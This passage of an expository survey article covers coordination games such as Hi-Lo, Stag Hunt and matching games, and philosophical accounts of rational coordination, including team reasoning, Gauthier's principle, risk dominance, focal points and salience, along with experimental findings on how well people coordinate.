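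David Hodgson was the first to notice this puzzle, in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967). He was criticizing *act-utilitarianism*, the view that an act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. Suppose the payoffs in the footballers' table measure the overall good, and both players are act-utilitarians who know that the other is one too. If both go left, each has done the best thing available given what the other did, so both have acted rightly, although together they could have done better. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* gives an example with a wider gap, in which two people called Whiff and Poof produce 10 units of good if both push and 6 if neither does. Both can still satisfy act-utilitarianism when neither pushes.

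*Rule-utilitarianism* tells each person to follow the rule that would do the most good if everyone followed it. For the footballers, that rule is to go right. Many philosophers at the time thought that rule-utilitarianism was a special case of act-utilitarianism. Hodgson's game shows that the two theories can give different guidance even to people who share a goal and make no mistakes.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Handout 15: Singer, "Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?"* quotes Hodgson's stronger charge that acting on the act-utilitarian principle would probably have worse consequences than following more specific moral rules, even if nobody misapplied the principle. The footballers' game doesn't establish this, because it shows only that act-utilitarians *may* end up at the worse equilibrium.

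One of Hodgson's arguments for the stronger charge concerned truthfulness. He held that any reason highly rational act-utilitarians had to tell the truth, or to expect it from each other, would already assume that people tell the truth. David Lewis's *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972) objects that Hodgson tacitly allows these utilitarians no premises beyond those in the description of the example, according to the paper's abstract on PhilArchive. Real people know much more. For example, a footballer who has watched a teammate go right in training has evidence about what the teammate will do next. This is a good defence of act-utilitarianism as a guide for actual people, but it does not solve the puzzle about rationality, because the footballer's reason comes from the teammate's record, not from the teammate's rationality or the payoffs.

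Goodwill does not remove the problem either. Gold and Sugden take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 8 each, two defectors get 6 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets nothing. If both players instead try to maximise their average payoff, mutual cooperation is worth 8, mutual defection 6, and either outcome with only one cooperator 5. Defecting is no longer always the best reply, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium. The players' interests no longer conflict, but they now face a version of Hi-Lo.

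Some moral philosophers have concluded that the agents need to think about their options together. Donald Regan proposed in 1980 that each person should work with whoever else is cooperating to bring about the best results the group can achieve. In *Doing Our "Best"?*, Hayward (2023) argues that people can view their options collectively in ways that make better outcomes available than strict act-utilitarianism would. Hayward therefore rejects act-utilitarianism as a complete account of moral reasons, even for someone who starts from purely utilitarian premises.

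### Gauthier's Principle of Coordination

The philosopher David Gauthier thought a smaller repair would do. In *Coordination* (1975), he accepts that act-utilitarianism alone doesn't require the footballers to go right. But it doesn't require anything impossible or contradictory either, so one can add a principle for the cases it leaves open.

Colman (2003) quotes Gauthier's *Principle of Coordination* in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*. Under this principle, if exactly one outcome is both optimal and a best equilibrium, each person should choose the action that makes it possible. Gauthier also used the principle to explain how people coordinate on options that stand out, but it applies directly to Hi-Lo, where it implies that each player should choose right.

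The principle is consistent with standard game theory. It narrows the set of equilibria and can never eliminate them all. But A should follow it only if B will, so Gauthier has to explain why A may expect this of B.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier requires each rational player to respond rationally to what they expect of others, to expect others to do the same, and to believe that others' expectations reflect that player's own choices and expectations. Sugden compares this to imagining a book that gives the uniquely rational choice for every game. If all players owned the book and accepted its authority, A could look up the footballers' game, read "right", and be confident that B would read the same.

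But someone could also write a book that recommends left. Left is the best reply to left, so players who trusted this book would have no reason to depart from it, and Gauthier's conditions would also be met. To show that the book recommending right is the authoritative one, Gauthier would need to derive that recommendation from individual rationality, and that derivation is missing. Sugden thinks the principle is sensible but that Gauthier has misdescribed it. It tells the players, in the plural, how to act, whereas an act-utilitarian asks only about the consequences of one person's act.

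Gauthier accepted reasoning about what "we" should do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Morals by Agreement* argues that a rational person will do their part in the joint strategy the players would have agreed on, given enough assurance that the other player will too. Sugden sees no good reason to allow this reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Hi-Lo.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

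In 1988, Harsanyi and Selten tried to develop a theory that selects one equilibrium in every game. They compare equilibria in two ways. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if it is at least as good for every player and better for at least one. *Risk dominance* compares how sure players must be that the others will play their part in each equilibrium before it makes sense to play their own.

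Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, explains how to calculate risk dominance in games with two players, two options and two strict equilibria. For each player, the calculation takes the lowest probability of the other choosing X at which X is a best reply. If these two probabilities sum to less than 1, the equilibrium in which both choose X risk-dominates the other. Going right is a best reply for each footballer if the other goes right with a probability of at least 10/21. The two thresholds sum to 20/21, so right–right both risk-dominates and payoff-dominates left–left.

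The two criteria can disagree. In the *Stag Hunt*, a game based on a story by Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only if both try, while either can catch a hare alone. Van Damme uses these payoffs:

| | Player 2: stag | Player 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1: hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both hunters do better if they hunt the stag together, but stag is each hunter's best reply only if the other chooses it with a probability above 2/3. The two hunters' thresholds sum to 4/3, which is more than 1, so hare–hare risk-dominates stag–stag.

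Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority because they argued that rational players can rely on each other's collective rationality. Van Damme doesn't find their arguments fully convincing, and Gold and Colman report that Harsanyi and Selten themselves considered the principle an unsatisfactory stopgap. Harsanyi abandoned it in 1995, persuaded by an argument that the game theorist Robert Aumann had made about a similar Stag Hunt. If the hunters could talk beforehand, each would want the other to hunt the stag, whatever they planned to do themselves, since even a hare hunter gets 3 instead of 2 if the other goes after the stag. A promise to hunt the stag is therefore no evidence of what the speaker plans to do.

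Aumann's argument doesn't apply to Hi-Lo, because a footballer who intends to go left wants the other to go left too, and so has no motive to announce "right". One word would therefore solve the footballers' problem if they had time to speak. Without it, payoff dominance, like Gauthier's principle, identifies the better equilibrium but gives A no grounds for predicting what B will do.

Risk dominance is a more promising reason for an individual to choose a strategy, because it takes account of A's doubts about B. Harsanyi and Selten also derived it from a few axioms for games of this size. For instance, the ranking of two equilibria should depend only on which strategies are best replies to which, and the favoured equilibrium should stay favoured if it becomes more attractive to a player. But A can't infer from these conditions on the ranking how likely B is to go right, and if that probability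 is below 10/21, A should go left whatever the ranking. Players also can't assume that others will follow payoff dominance and risk dominance when both favour the same equilibrium. In the experiment reported in *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, only half the participants chose the strategy belonging to such an equilibrium.

### Starting from a random opponent

If A knows nothing about B, perhaps A can apply the principle of insufficient reason and treat B as equally likely to go left or right. Going right is then worth 5.5 and going left 5, so A goes right.

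B can reason in the same way as A. If the argument is sound, B will certainly go right, so A was wrong to treat B's choice as random, with a 1/2 chance of going right. Gold and Colman call the argument fallacious for this reason.

Whether this reasoning leads A to go right depends on the belief A starts from. If A starts from an even split, A goes right, and right becomes an even better choice once A realises that B will go right too. But suppose A starts by thinking that B is 55% likely to go left, perhaps because people tend to pick whatever comes first. Right is now worth 4.95 and left 5.5, so A goes left. If B reasons likewise, A becomes certain that B will go left, which makes left an even better choice. To justify going right, A needs a reason to start from the even split rather than some other belief, and the reason given, that it describes B's behaviour, is false.

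*Level-k* theories use this kind of reasoning to model how people behave. A level-0 player chooses at random or follows a simple habit. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. Everyone from level 1 upwards goes right if level-0 players choose left and right equally often, but goes left if level-0 players choose left 55% of the time.

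This may accurately describe how people reason, and later experiments have tested it against rival explanations. But it has an obvious flaw as an account of rational choice, because the players are systematically mistaken about each other. When two level-1 footballers meet, each wrongly believes that the other is choosing at random.

Gold and Colman discuss two other proposals that reach the better equilibrium through a supposition that isn't true. In *Stackelberg reasoning*, each player chooses as though the other could foresee the choice and reply to it. Going right would then bring 11 and going left 10. In *virtual bargaining*, players ask what they would agree on if they could negotiate, and then do it. But the footballers can't foresee each other's choices and haven't negotiated. Gold and Colman borrow a remark by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that a hypothetical contract is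 not a contract at all. That the players *would* have agreed on right gives A no rational grounds to expect B to go right, unless A also knows that B thinks this way. (Expecting B to choose as A does, which is more plausible if B is a copy, raises a separate dispute about whether such a correlation is a reason to act.)

### Team reasoning

Each of these proposals is meant to give A a belief about B. *Team reasoning*, which Sugden and Bacharach developed separately, does not require A's choice to be a reply to such a belief. Bacharach defines it as working out the best feasible combination of actions for all the team's members and then doing one's own part in it (quoted in *What Is Team Reasoning?*, Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science).

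Gold and Sugden write this out as an argument with explicit premises. Applied to the footballers, it runs as follows for A:

1. I belong to the group consisting of A and B.
2. We have common knowledge that each of us identifies with this group, meaning that each thinks of it as a single agent with a single objective.
3. We have common knowledge that each of us wants the chance of a goal to be as high as possible.
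4. We have common knowledge that right–right is the only combination that makes it highest.
5. Therefore, I should go right.

Best-reply reasoning can only conclude that A should go right if B is likely enough to do so. This argument reaches its conclusion without that condition, which ends the regress. B can use the same argument, and since the premises are common knowledge, A can also work out that B will go right. The argument therefore produces the expectation that Gauthier needed as a starting point.

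Critics can object that A asked what A should do, but the argument is about what a different agent, the pair, should do. Gold and Sugden reply that all reasoning about means and ends presupposes an agent who has those ends. Ordinary decision theory presupposes an individual, and their argument reduces to ordinary individual reasoning when the group has only one member. On this view, a player who thinks as "I" and a player who thinks as "we" can both reason validly, because they start from different premises.

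That leaves open whether A *ought* to think as "we". Bacharach considered this a matter of psychology. He thought that games like Hi-Lo tend to make people see a problem as one "for us", and that those who see it that way team reason. Sugden holds that people choose whether to endorse team reasoning, and that rationality doesn't require them to endorse it. Susan Hurley argued that a person should choose whichever unit of agency best serves their goals. Gold, in *Team Reasoning*, objects that goals always belong to some agent, so there is no neutral position from which to compare units, and it isn't clear why the individual's goals should decide. Hurley's proposal also seems to bring back the regress, because if A joins the team only to serve A's goals better, A first needs to know whether B is joining.

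This objection to team reasoning is weaker in Hi-Lo than in other games. The footballers want the same thing as individuals and as a team, so thinking as "we" requires no sacrifice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, team reasoning can lead a player to cooperate, which leaves that player worse off as an individual than defecting would, whatever the other does. Someone might reasonably accept the change of agent in Hi-Lo but resist it in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

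The second premise raises a more serious worry, because the argument works only if A knows that B also identifies with the pair. In *Team reasoning and shared intention*, Roth asks what justifies this belief. Without an answer, A faces the same regress as before, but about how B thinks rather than what B will choose.

Bacharach's answer was to let players be uncertain about whether the other player identifies with the pair. Suppose that each footballer does so with probability ω, and that those who do, the team reasoners, look for the plan that is best given what everyone else does. If the other players choose evenly between left and right, team reasoners should go right however small ω is. But if the other players all go left, a team reasoners' plan of going right yields 11 when both footballers are team reasoners, 10 when neither is, and 0 when only one is. Its expected value is 11ω² +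 10(1 − ω)², which exceeds the 10 from always going left only if ω is above 20/21, about 95%. So a team reasoner may still need to predict what players who don't identify with the pair will do.

Sugden instead accounts for the uncertainty by making the commitment conditional. In *The logic of team reasoning* (2003), people act as team members only if they have assurance that the others have endorsed the same principle. Gold and Sugden compare this to ratifying an international treaty, which is a real commitment but has no effect until enough countries have ratified it. Assurance might come from public promises or from experience of how people in a population behave.

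A team reasoner still needs evidence about B, much as in Lewis's reply to Hodgson, but the evidence is more general. For A to choose right by best-reply reasoning, A's evidence has to bear on whether B will choose right in this game. Evidence that B is a team reasoner can come from quite different games, and A can use it to predict B's choice in any Hi-Lo game they play, including ones new to both of them. Team reasoning doesn't derive the choice of right from individual rationality, which seems impossible, but it does state what else the players need to have in common.

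Sugden's more recent version lacks some of this advantage. Gold and Colman note that, since 2011, Sugden has counted a practice as a solution if it leaves everyone better off than they could secure alone, even if a better practice exists. Both footballers going left therefore also counts as a solution.

### When two joint plans are equally good

If the chance of a goal is instead 11% on either side, the footballers are again playing a matching game with two equally good equilibria. Every argument for going right then fails, because each assumed that going right gave a better chance of a goal.

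Gauthier's principle requires a single best equilibrium, so, as Janssen observes, it can't be applied when there are two. Neither equilibrium payoff-dominates the other. Neither risk-dominates either, because each footballer prefers a given side once the probability that the other will choose it exceeds 1/2, and this threshold is the same for both sides. Harsanyi and Selten insist that a symmetric game should have a symmetric solution, which here is for both players to mix evenly and halve their chance of a goal. A level-1 player, who assumes that the opponent chooses at random, expects 5.5 from either side and has no reason to prefer one. Stackelberg reasoning and virtual bargaining don't break the tie either.

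Team reasoning also reaches no conclusion here, because its fourth premise is that only one combination is best. Gold and Sugden leave open what a team should do when this is false. Gold and Colman suggest that Bacharach's theory could let the team randomise, but this would again give the footballers a 5.5% chance of a goal. They add that Sugden's later version lets players follow an established convention that they couldn't have discovered by reasoning about what is best.

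Both penny games have such a tie. A team reasoner can conclude that "we should say the same word" in one and "we should say different words" in the other, but a player can't work out from either conclusion which word to say.

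## Focal points and whether it is rational to follow them

Most people who play the matching game with heads and tails say heads. The payoffs don't favour heads and it has no logical advantage over tails, but it is the more prominent word, and each player can expect the other to see that. Schelling called an outcome like heads–heads a *focal point*, meaning that players' expectations converge on it because it stands out to all of them. Writers usually call this prominence *salience*, a term from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969).

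### Schelling's clues

Suppose a husband and wife lose each other in a department store. They need a meeting place that each can expect the other to pick. They might both think of the lost-and-found desk, as a kind of joke, or each might work out where they would have agreed to meet if they had discussed it beforehand. Either will do if both think of it. Sugden quotes Schelling as saying that "any key that is mutually recognized as the key becomes the key".

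In Sugden's reconstruction of the reasoning, each player starts from the fact that both need a single clue that points to a single outcome. A player who finds something that is more obviously a clue than anything else uses it without asking whether it is a rational one. In one of Schelling's games, the two ways of matching are equally good, but a player who fails to match does slightly better with one option than with the other. Schelling's players take this small difference as a hint about which option to match on, because they need some excuse for treating one outcome as special and can find no better one. They don't calculate how much the difference should affect their choice.

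Finding a clue takes both imagination and logic. When Schelling asked people to write the same positive whole number as a partner, many wrote 1. Too many numbers could pass for a favourite, but only 1 is the smallest. Being unique isn't enough, though, because 2 is also unique as the only even prime. Hosni (2009), in *Interpretation, Coordination and Conformity*, describes focal points as both unique and obvious. In Hosni's example, two robotic rovers on Mars have lost contact and must choose the same meeting place. A perfectly round crater is a good candidate if each rover can expect the other to see it that way too.

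Schelling held that people do use focal points to coordinate and that they should. A theory of rational play has to recommend strategies at least as good as the ones people use without it. In the matching game, the best strategy a theorist can recommend from the payoff table alone is choosing heads or tails with equal probability, which wins half the time. If most people say heads, a player who says heads wins more often than that, so people do better without the theorist's advice.

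Sugden and Zamarron Hernandez (2006), in *Finding the key*, defend Schelling's account as a sound theory of how rational players coordinate, although it is not a deductive system like classical game theory. Sugden sees the case for it as pragmatic. Choosing the salient option is good advice for each player, given how other people already tend to choose. The advice gets better as more people follow it, and everyone does better if all follow it than if nobody does. But the first claim depends on how people actually tend to choose, so it doesn't establish that two rational players who knew nothing about people would have any reason to choose the salient option.

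### Whether standing out is a reason

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks that rationality alone would give people no reason to follow a focal point. In *Rationality and Salience* (1989), she imagines a kidnapper holding two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells. Each has a red, a blue, a yellow and a purple button. If both press the same colour they go free, and otherwise they die. Over a loudspeaker, both hear a radio report that the tablecloths, the waiters' jackets and even the food at the President's birthday party will be red. Red now stands out, and each knows that it stands out for the other. They also have common knowledge that both are rational and want to live, but they know nothing about how people usually behave in such a situation.

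Sally should press red if Joe will, and Joe should press red if Sally will, so they face the same regress as the footballers. Sally knows which colour stands out, but she still has no grounds for predicting what Joe will do.

Gilbert varies the story to show that an option can stand out without being worth choosing. Suppose the radio instead reports only that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and would do anything to avoid it. Red then stands out more than any other colour, but it does so because neither will press it. It's hard to see how that gives them any reason to press red.

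The philosopher Jane Heal had argued that players have good reason to choose the salient option because doing so is the only way, or the most reliable way, to coordinate. Gilbert replies that it would work equally well if both pressed blue. Heal is right that Sally and Joe each need to single out one colour as the one to press, but red's salience singles it out only in the sense that both notice it.

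Schelling and Gilbert disagree less than they seem to. Gilbert accepts that people tend to choose what stands out, and that someone who knows this has a reason to do the same. She denies that the tendency itself comes from reasoning. Schelling was giving advice to people who could draw on what they knew of each other, while Gilbert deliberately assumes they have no such knowledge. Her argument therefore doesn't count against his advice, but it means that rationality and salience together can't explain why the advice works.

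In *Convention*, Lewis had supplied the missing premise. An outcome is salient, in his account, if it is unique in some conspicuous respect that the players will notice and expect each other to notice. It needn't be good, and could even be uniquely bad. Each player has a reason to aim for it if they believe that the others tend to do so when they have no stronger ground for choosing. The players don't need to have this tendency, as long as each believes that the others have it.

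Gilbert points out that everyone might then be wrong about everyone else. Each person would act for a reason while supposing that the others acted from unreasoned habit, much as two level-1 players each suppose that the other is choosing at random. Gilbert finds it more plausible that people really feel a pull towards what stands out and, knowing that others feel it too, see no reason to resist it.

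Schönherr (2021), in *Salience reasoning in coordination games*, objects that a player's own pull towards the salient option is irrelevant to what she should rationally choose. If you still feel the pull and I no longer do, I should still choose the salient option, because I expect you to. If I learn that you will choose something else, I should ignore my own pull and match your choice. This seems right about what justifies the choice, but the pull still helps explain it, because it makes the players' beliefs about each other true.

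### Precedent

Past success is one of the most common sources of salience. In Schönherr's main example, you and I want to have lunch together and don't care whether it's at McDonald's or Wendy's. We have always gone to McDonald's. On Lewis's model, each of us can see that the other knows about this precedent, and I infer from it that you will go to McDonald's again. I also have reason to believe that you share my background information and standards of inference, so I conclude that you expect me there too, that you expect me to expect you there, and so on. These expectations give each of us sufficient reason to go.

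Schönherr argues that the model undermines itself. Suppose I learn that you expect me at Wendy's today. You will go where you expect me to be, so I should go to Wendy's, and it no longer matters where we have eaten before. Schönherr thinks precedent is also irrelevant when I believe you expect me at McDonald's, because that belief is enough to predict where you will go. But if I may not use precedent to predict what you will do, then you, reasoning as I do, may not use it to predict what I will do, and my belief about what you expect has no support. Schönherr's remedy is to let players rely on precedent only while they suspend judgment about what the other expects.

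The Wendy's case is convincing, but the step from there to the McDonald's case is weaker. At Wendy's, I have separate evidence about your expectation, and it overrides the precedent. In the ordinary case, I believe that you expect me at McDonald's *because* we have always gone there. The precedent then still seems to support my prediction, though indirectly, through my belief about your expectation. Schönherr answers that it makes no difference how I came by that belief. It may make no difference to what I should do once I have the belief, but I still needed grounds for forming it.

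Another weakness of Lewis's model is that it assumes the players share standards of inference. In Goyal and Janssen's projection problem, a run of successes fits both "repeat" and "switch". The problem arises because the payoffs don't determine which standards to use. In *Rationality, coordination, and convention* (1990), Gilbert likewise concludes that a successful precedent doesn't enable purely rational agents to coordinate, and suggests they may need commitments like those that agreements create.

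### Gauthier's two trains

Gauthier agreed that salience by itself gives a utility maximiser no reason to act. He thought it could still help players coordinate indirectly, by changing how they describe their options.

The example in Gauthier's *Coordination* (1975) takes place when two railway companies ran competing services from Leicester to London. You have written to say that your train arrives at 12.5, as timetables then put five past twelve, and I have agreed to meet it. Too late to write again, we both realise that two trains arrive at that time. The Midland Railway's train goes to St Pancras and the Great Central's to Marylebone. Neither of us minds which station we meet at, so we face a matching game, here with a payoff of 5 for meeting:

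| | You: Midland | You: Great Central |
|---|---|---|
| Me: St Pancras | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Me: Marylebone | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

The Midland ran more trains on the route and carried more passengers. If we both know this, and know that we both know it, the Midland train is the salient choice. Gauthier rejected the idea of adding a principle that requires everyone to aim for a unique salient outcome, because it wouldn't be based on the utilities of the consequences and might conflict with the instruction to maximise utility.

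Instead, he has each of us choose between *seeking* the salient outcome, which means taking the Midland train or going to St Pancras, and *ignoring* salience, which means picking a train or station at random. If we both seek, we meet for certain and each get 5. If I seek and you ignore, I am at St Pancras and you arrive there half the time, so each of us can expect 2.5. If we both ignore, all four combinations of train and station are equally likely and we meet in two of them, so each of us can again expect 2.5.

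| | You: seek | You: ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Me: seek | 5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Me: ignore | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

This table has a single best outcome, so Gauthier's Principle of Coordination now applies, and under it we should both seek. We may not need the principle, because seeking does better than ignoring if the other player seeks, and equally well if the other player ignores.

All the work lies in the change of description. Janssen credits Gilbert with showing that Gauthier had no good reason to stop at two options. Anyone who thinks of seeking what is salient can also think of seeking what is *not* salient, which here means the Great Central train and Marylebone. Janssen sets out the enlarged table:

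| | Seek salient | Ignore | Seek non-salient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek salient | 5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 0 |
| Ignore | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Seek non-salient | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 5, 5 |

Two outcomes are now tied at 5, so the Principle of Coordination again does not select one. Seeking the salient outcome is also no longer safe, because it yields nothing if the other player seeks the non-salient one.

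This problem arises because there are only two stations. If there were three, two people who both avoided the salient one would still have to choose between the other two, and would meet only half the time. Seeking salience would then be the only way to guarantee 5. With two options, any feature that distinguishes one also distinguishes the other as the one that lacks it. The same problem arose in repeated play, where a single success distinguished both the option the players had used and the one they hadn't.

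In her own discussion of Gauthier, Gilbert raises an objection that applies however many options there are. Redescribing the problem helps me only if you redescribe it in the same way, so I have a reason to do it only if I expect you to. We then have to coordinate on a description. Sugden similarly complains that Gauthier's players must already recognise together which characteristic is the obvious one to use. If they can do that, they have already achieved the meeting of minds that Schelling described, and could have chosen St Pancras without redescribing the problem.

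### Bacharach's wooden blocks

Michael Bacharach's *variable frame theory* (1993) avoids this difficulty by not letting players choose how they describe their options. A player's *frame* is the set of features they see the options as having, which are whatever features happen to come to mind. The player can deliberately choose only what the frame lets them describe.

Sugden describes the simplest case, in which two players each see a picture of nine triangles and one circle, and win if they mark the same shape. A player who sees nothing to distinguish the triangles has three options: mark any shape, mark any triangle or mark the circle. If both players take the same option, they match with probability 1/10, 1/9 or 1, respectively. Choosing among these options is therefore a Hi-Lo game with the circle as the high option, even though the original game seemed to have ten equally good outcomes.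 Considering "not the circle" as an option does not change this here, because it only leads a player to mark a random triangle.

Players may notice different things, as in Bacharach's main example. Two players choose among ten wooden blocks, and each wins a prize if they choose the same one. Two blocks are yellow and eight are red. One red block has a wavy grain, and the other nine blocks have a straight grain. Everyone notices the colours, but a player notices the grain only with probability *v*, which Bacharach calls its *availability*. A player who has noticed the grain also assigns probability *v* to the other player having noticed it.

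Nothing distinguishes the two yellow blocks, so a player who wants a yellow block has to pick one at random. Two players who both want yellow match half the time. If both want red, they match one time in eight, and if both pick at random from all ten blocks, they match one time in ten. Players who have noticed only the colours should therefore choose yellow.

Players who have noticed the grain can also choose the wavy block. If they all do, each wins when the other player has noticed the grain too, which has probability *v*. If they all choose yellow instead, everyone is choosing yellow and each wins with probability 1/2. So a player who notices the grain should choose the wavy block if *v* is above 1/2 and a yellow one if it is below, even though the wavy block is rarer. Choosing a block for its straight grain is never best, because it wins only one time in nine.

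This compares two plans, each of which assumes that both players follow it. For the wavy plan to be an equilibrium, it only has to be true that no player could gain by abandoning it alone. Suppose that I have noticed the grain and choose yellow, while other players who notice it choose the wavy block. I can win only if you have missed the grain, and then only half the time, so my chance is (1 − *v*)/2. Keeping to the wavy block gives me *v*. The plan is therefore an equilibrium if

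*v* ≥ (1 − *v*)/2, which means *v* ≥ 1/3.

The yellow plan is an equilibrium whatever the value of *v*, because a player who chooses the wavy block alone never wins. The table gives the chance of winning for a player who has noticed the grain:

| Chance *v* that the other notices | Both follow the wavy plan | I switch to yellow, the other follows the wavy plan | Both follow the yellow plan |
|---|---|---|---|
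| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The wavy plan is an equilibrium at both 0.4 and 0.6, worse than yellow at 0.4 and better at 0.6. But yellow is still an equilibrium at 0.6, and a player looking for a best reply can't tell which plan the other player will follow. Bacharach therefore still needs something like the Principle of Coordination to conclude that players should choose the plan that is better for both. He has turned the problem of following a focal point into the problem of choosing the high option in Hi-Lo, so whatever justifies that choice, such as team reasoning, must also justify following the focal point.

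The threshold of 1/2 also applies only from the point of view of a player who has already noticed the grain. Players who miss it do worse under the wavy plan, because they still choose yellow while some of their partners don't. If the two players notice the grain independently, the wavy plan succeeds overall with probability *v*² + (1 − *v*)²/2, which exceeds 1/2 only if *v* is above 2/3. At *v* = 0.6, a player who sees the grain wins 60% of the time, but pairs overall win only 44% of the time, compared with 50% under the yellow plan. At that value, two people deciding before they look at the blocks whether to use any grain they see should decide against it.

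### Janssen's and Sugden's versions

In Bacharach's theory, players choose a best equilibrium even when several are tied. Janssen objects, as Goyal and Janssen did to Haller and Crawford, that this assumes the coordination the theory is meant to explain. Janssen's own version applies only when a single equilibrium is best, and it allows the options to have any number of attributes. Janssen reports that, in all but exceptional cases, players who reason this way do better than they would by ignoring the labels and choosing at random.

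Janssen's *Rationalizing Focal Points* (2001) bases its theory on the principle of insufficient reason and a principle of "individual team member rationality". The second principle is close to team reasoning, though Janssen regards it as a form of individual rationality. As in Hi-Lo, a player who simply chooses the best reply to what they expect the other player to do could object that the other may not be thinking as a team member.

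Restricting the theory to games with a single best equilibrium avoids the circularity but leaves some easy-looking games unsolved. Suppose there are only two blocks, one yellow and one red. Each is the only block of its colour, so choosing yellow and choosing red are equally good plans, and the theory selects neither. The same is true of heads and tails if the players can distinguish them only by name.

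In *A Theory of Focal Points*, Sugden (1995) separates the underlying game from each player's private description of it. A random procedure assigns the labels that each player sees on the options. A player chooses a *decision rule*, which picks a label for every description the player might have, and a criterion of collective rationality selects among the rules. How well the players can do depends on how closely their labels are correlated. If both see the same labels, they are sure to match by following the rule "choose heads". If the labels are independent, as with the left and right buttons in the two separate rooms, no rule does better than chance.

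Cases between these extremes are more like real life. Suppose there are three options, one of which comes to mind first for 80% of people and each of the others for 10%. Two players who each choose the option that came to mind first match 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). If each instead picks at random from the other two options, they match about 42% of the time. The best rule is therefore to choose what came to mind first, even though neither player can check whether their first thought was the common one.

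With only two options, this advantage disappears. If heads comes to mind first for 80% of people, players match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) whether they all say the first word they think of or all say the other one, since in the second case 80% say tails. Collective rationality therefore gives no reason to prefer either rule, although nearly everyone would find the first more natural. Gilbert's point about "seek the non-salient" applies here to the rules players might follow.

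### Where shared salience comes from

According to Janssen, his theory and Bacharach's explain how players can reason from what they notice, but not why they notice it or how they estimate what others notice. Players may fail to match because only one of them notices the grain. Even if both notice it, they may disagree about how likely the other was to do so, so that one chooses the wavy-grained block and the other a yellow one. Both theories thus assume that some salience is already shared. Sugden's version has a similar gap, because it includes the labelling procedure in the description of the game and doesn't derive it.

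Larrouy and Lecouteux (2018), in *Choosing in a Large World*, explain focal points by the players' membership of a common group. If you had to meet a stranger in Paris, you would probably go to the Eiffel Tower. If you both live in Paris, you might think of Châtelet–Les Halles, the main hub for commuter trains. If the other person is a colleague, you might think of the restaurant where you usually eat together. Larrouy and Lecouteux attribute this to "mindshaping", the process by which norms, routines and repeated dealings make people's minds more alike. Someone who shares your background can then use their own first thought as evidence of yours.

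Models of evolving behaviour describe one way such common ground could arise. In work that Janssen reviews, players drawn at random from a population meet to play a coordination game. They have some knowledge of recent play and assume that their opponent will act much as people did before. Occasionally a player makes an unexplained choice. Eventually one solution gains a lead by chance, more people hear of it and expect it, and joining the majority becomes the best choice. Once established, the convention usually lasts a long time. The economist Peyton Young used such a model to explain how every country in continental Europe came to drive on the right.

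The players in these models extrapolate from the past without asking why others would do the same, rather than reasoning from common knowledge of each other's rationality. The models therefore give a plausible account of how salience arose, but Gilbert could accept all of it and still say that reason alone didn't produce the convention. A shared history also helps least in situations that neither player has met before, which is when people most need focal points.

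Leaving the source of salience open also makes variable frame theory hard to test. If a player chooses the wavy block, one can say that they thought *v* was above 1/2, and if they choose a yellow one, that they thought it was below 1/2 or missed the grain. As Janssen notes, almost any choice fits the theory unless one can measure availability separately from the choices it is supposed to explain. In 1997, Bacharach and Michele Bernasconi tried to measure availability separately, estimating what people noticed from earlier experiments with the same participants and from their written reports. The theory then predicted choices fairly well, but the experiment tested it jointly with the assumption that this is a good way to measure what people notice.

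## How well people coordinate in experiments

Schelling tried nine matching games on what he called "an unscientific sample of respondents", and Janssen reports that people often did very well in all nine. When they had to write the same positive whole number as a partner, two-fifths wrote 1, so two respondents would match at least 16% of the time (0.4²). People who only had to write a number, with nobody to match, wrote a wide variety, so the need to match led many people to choose 1.

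### Answering and matching

In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), Mehta, Starmer and Sugden made the same comparison under controlled conditions. Some people simply answered requests such as "name a car manufacturer", "name a mountain" and "name a year", while others tried to give the same answer as a partner.

They measured success with a *coordination index*, the probability that two people drawn at random from the group gave the same answer. If *n* people take part and *m*ⱼ of them give answer *j*, the index is

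*c* = Σⱼ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

For example, if 30 of 50 people say heads and 20 say tails, the index is (30 × 29 + 20 × 19) / (50 × 49), or 0.51. If people choose at random among *k* options, the index is about 1/*k*, so even with this clear majority for heads, people coordinate barely better than they would by tossing coins.

The index also measures success in anti-matching games, because 1 − *c* is the probability that two people drawn at random differ. In a large group that probability can't exceed (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is also the limit for two copies with independent random numbers. The same limit applies to randomly paired strangers if nothing distinguishes them, even if none of them randomises.

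According to Janssen, people who were trying to match each other's answers had an index of 0.80 for car manufacturers, 0.79 for mountains and 0.51 for years. The index was much lower among people who answered without trying to match.

Mehta and colleagues distinguished three ways an answer can stand out. It has *primary salience* if it comes to mind first. It has *secondary salience* if a player chooses it because they expect it to come to the other player's mind first. It has *Schelling salience* if a player reaches it by looking for the selection rule most likely to produce a match if both players followed it.

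People guided only by primary salience would have answered the same way with or without a partner, so the gap between the two groups shows that something else influenced their answers. That could have been secondary salience, which amounts to level-k reasoning, or Schelling salience, which is closer to team reasoning. The gap doesn't show which, because either could lead two people to name the same mountain.

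Mehta and colleagues also ran ten "assignment games", for which they had proposed three selection rules in advance. The predicted answer was the most common one in seven of the eight games where the rules gave a prediction. But people matched almost as often in the other two games, so they were evidently finding rules that the experimenters hadn't listed.

### Small differences in payoff

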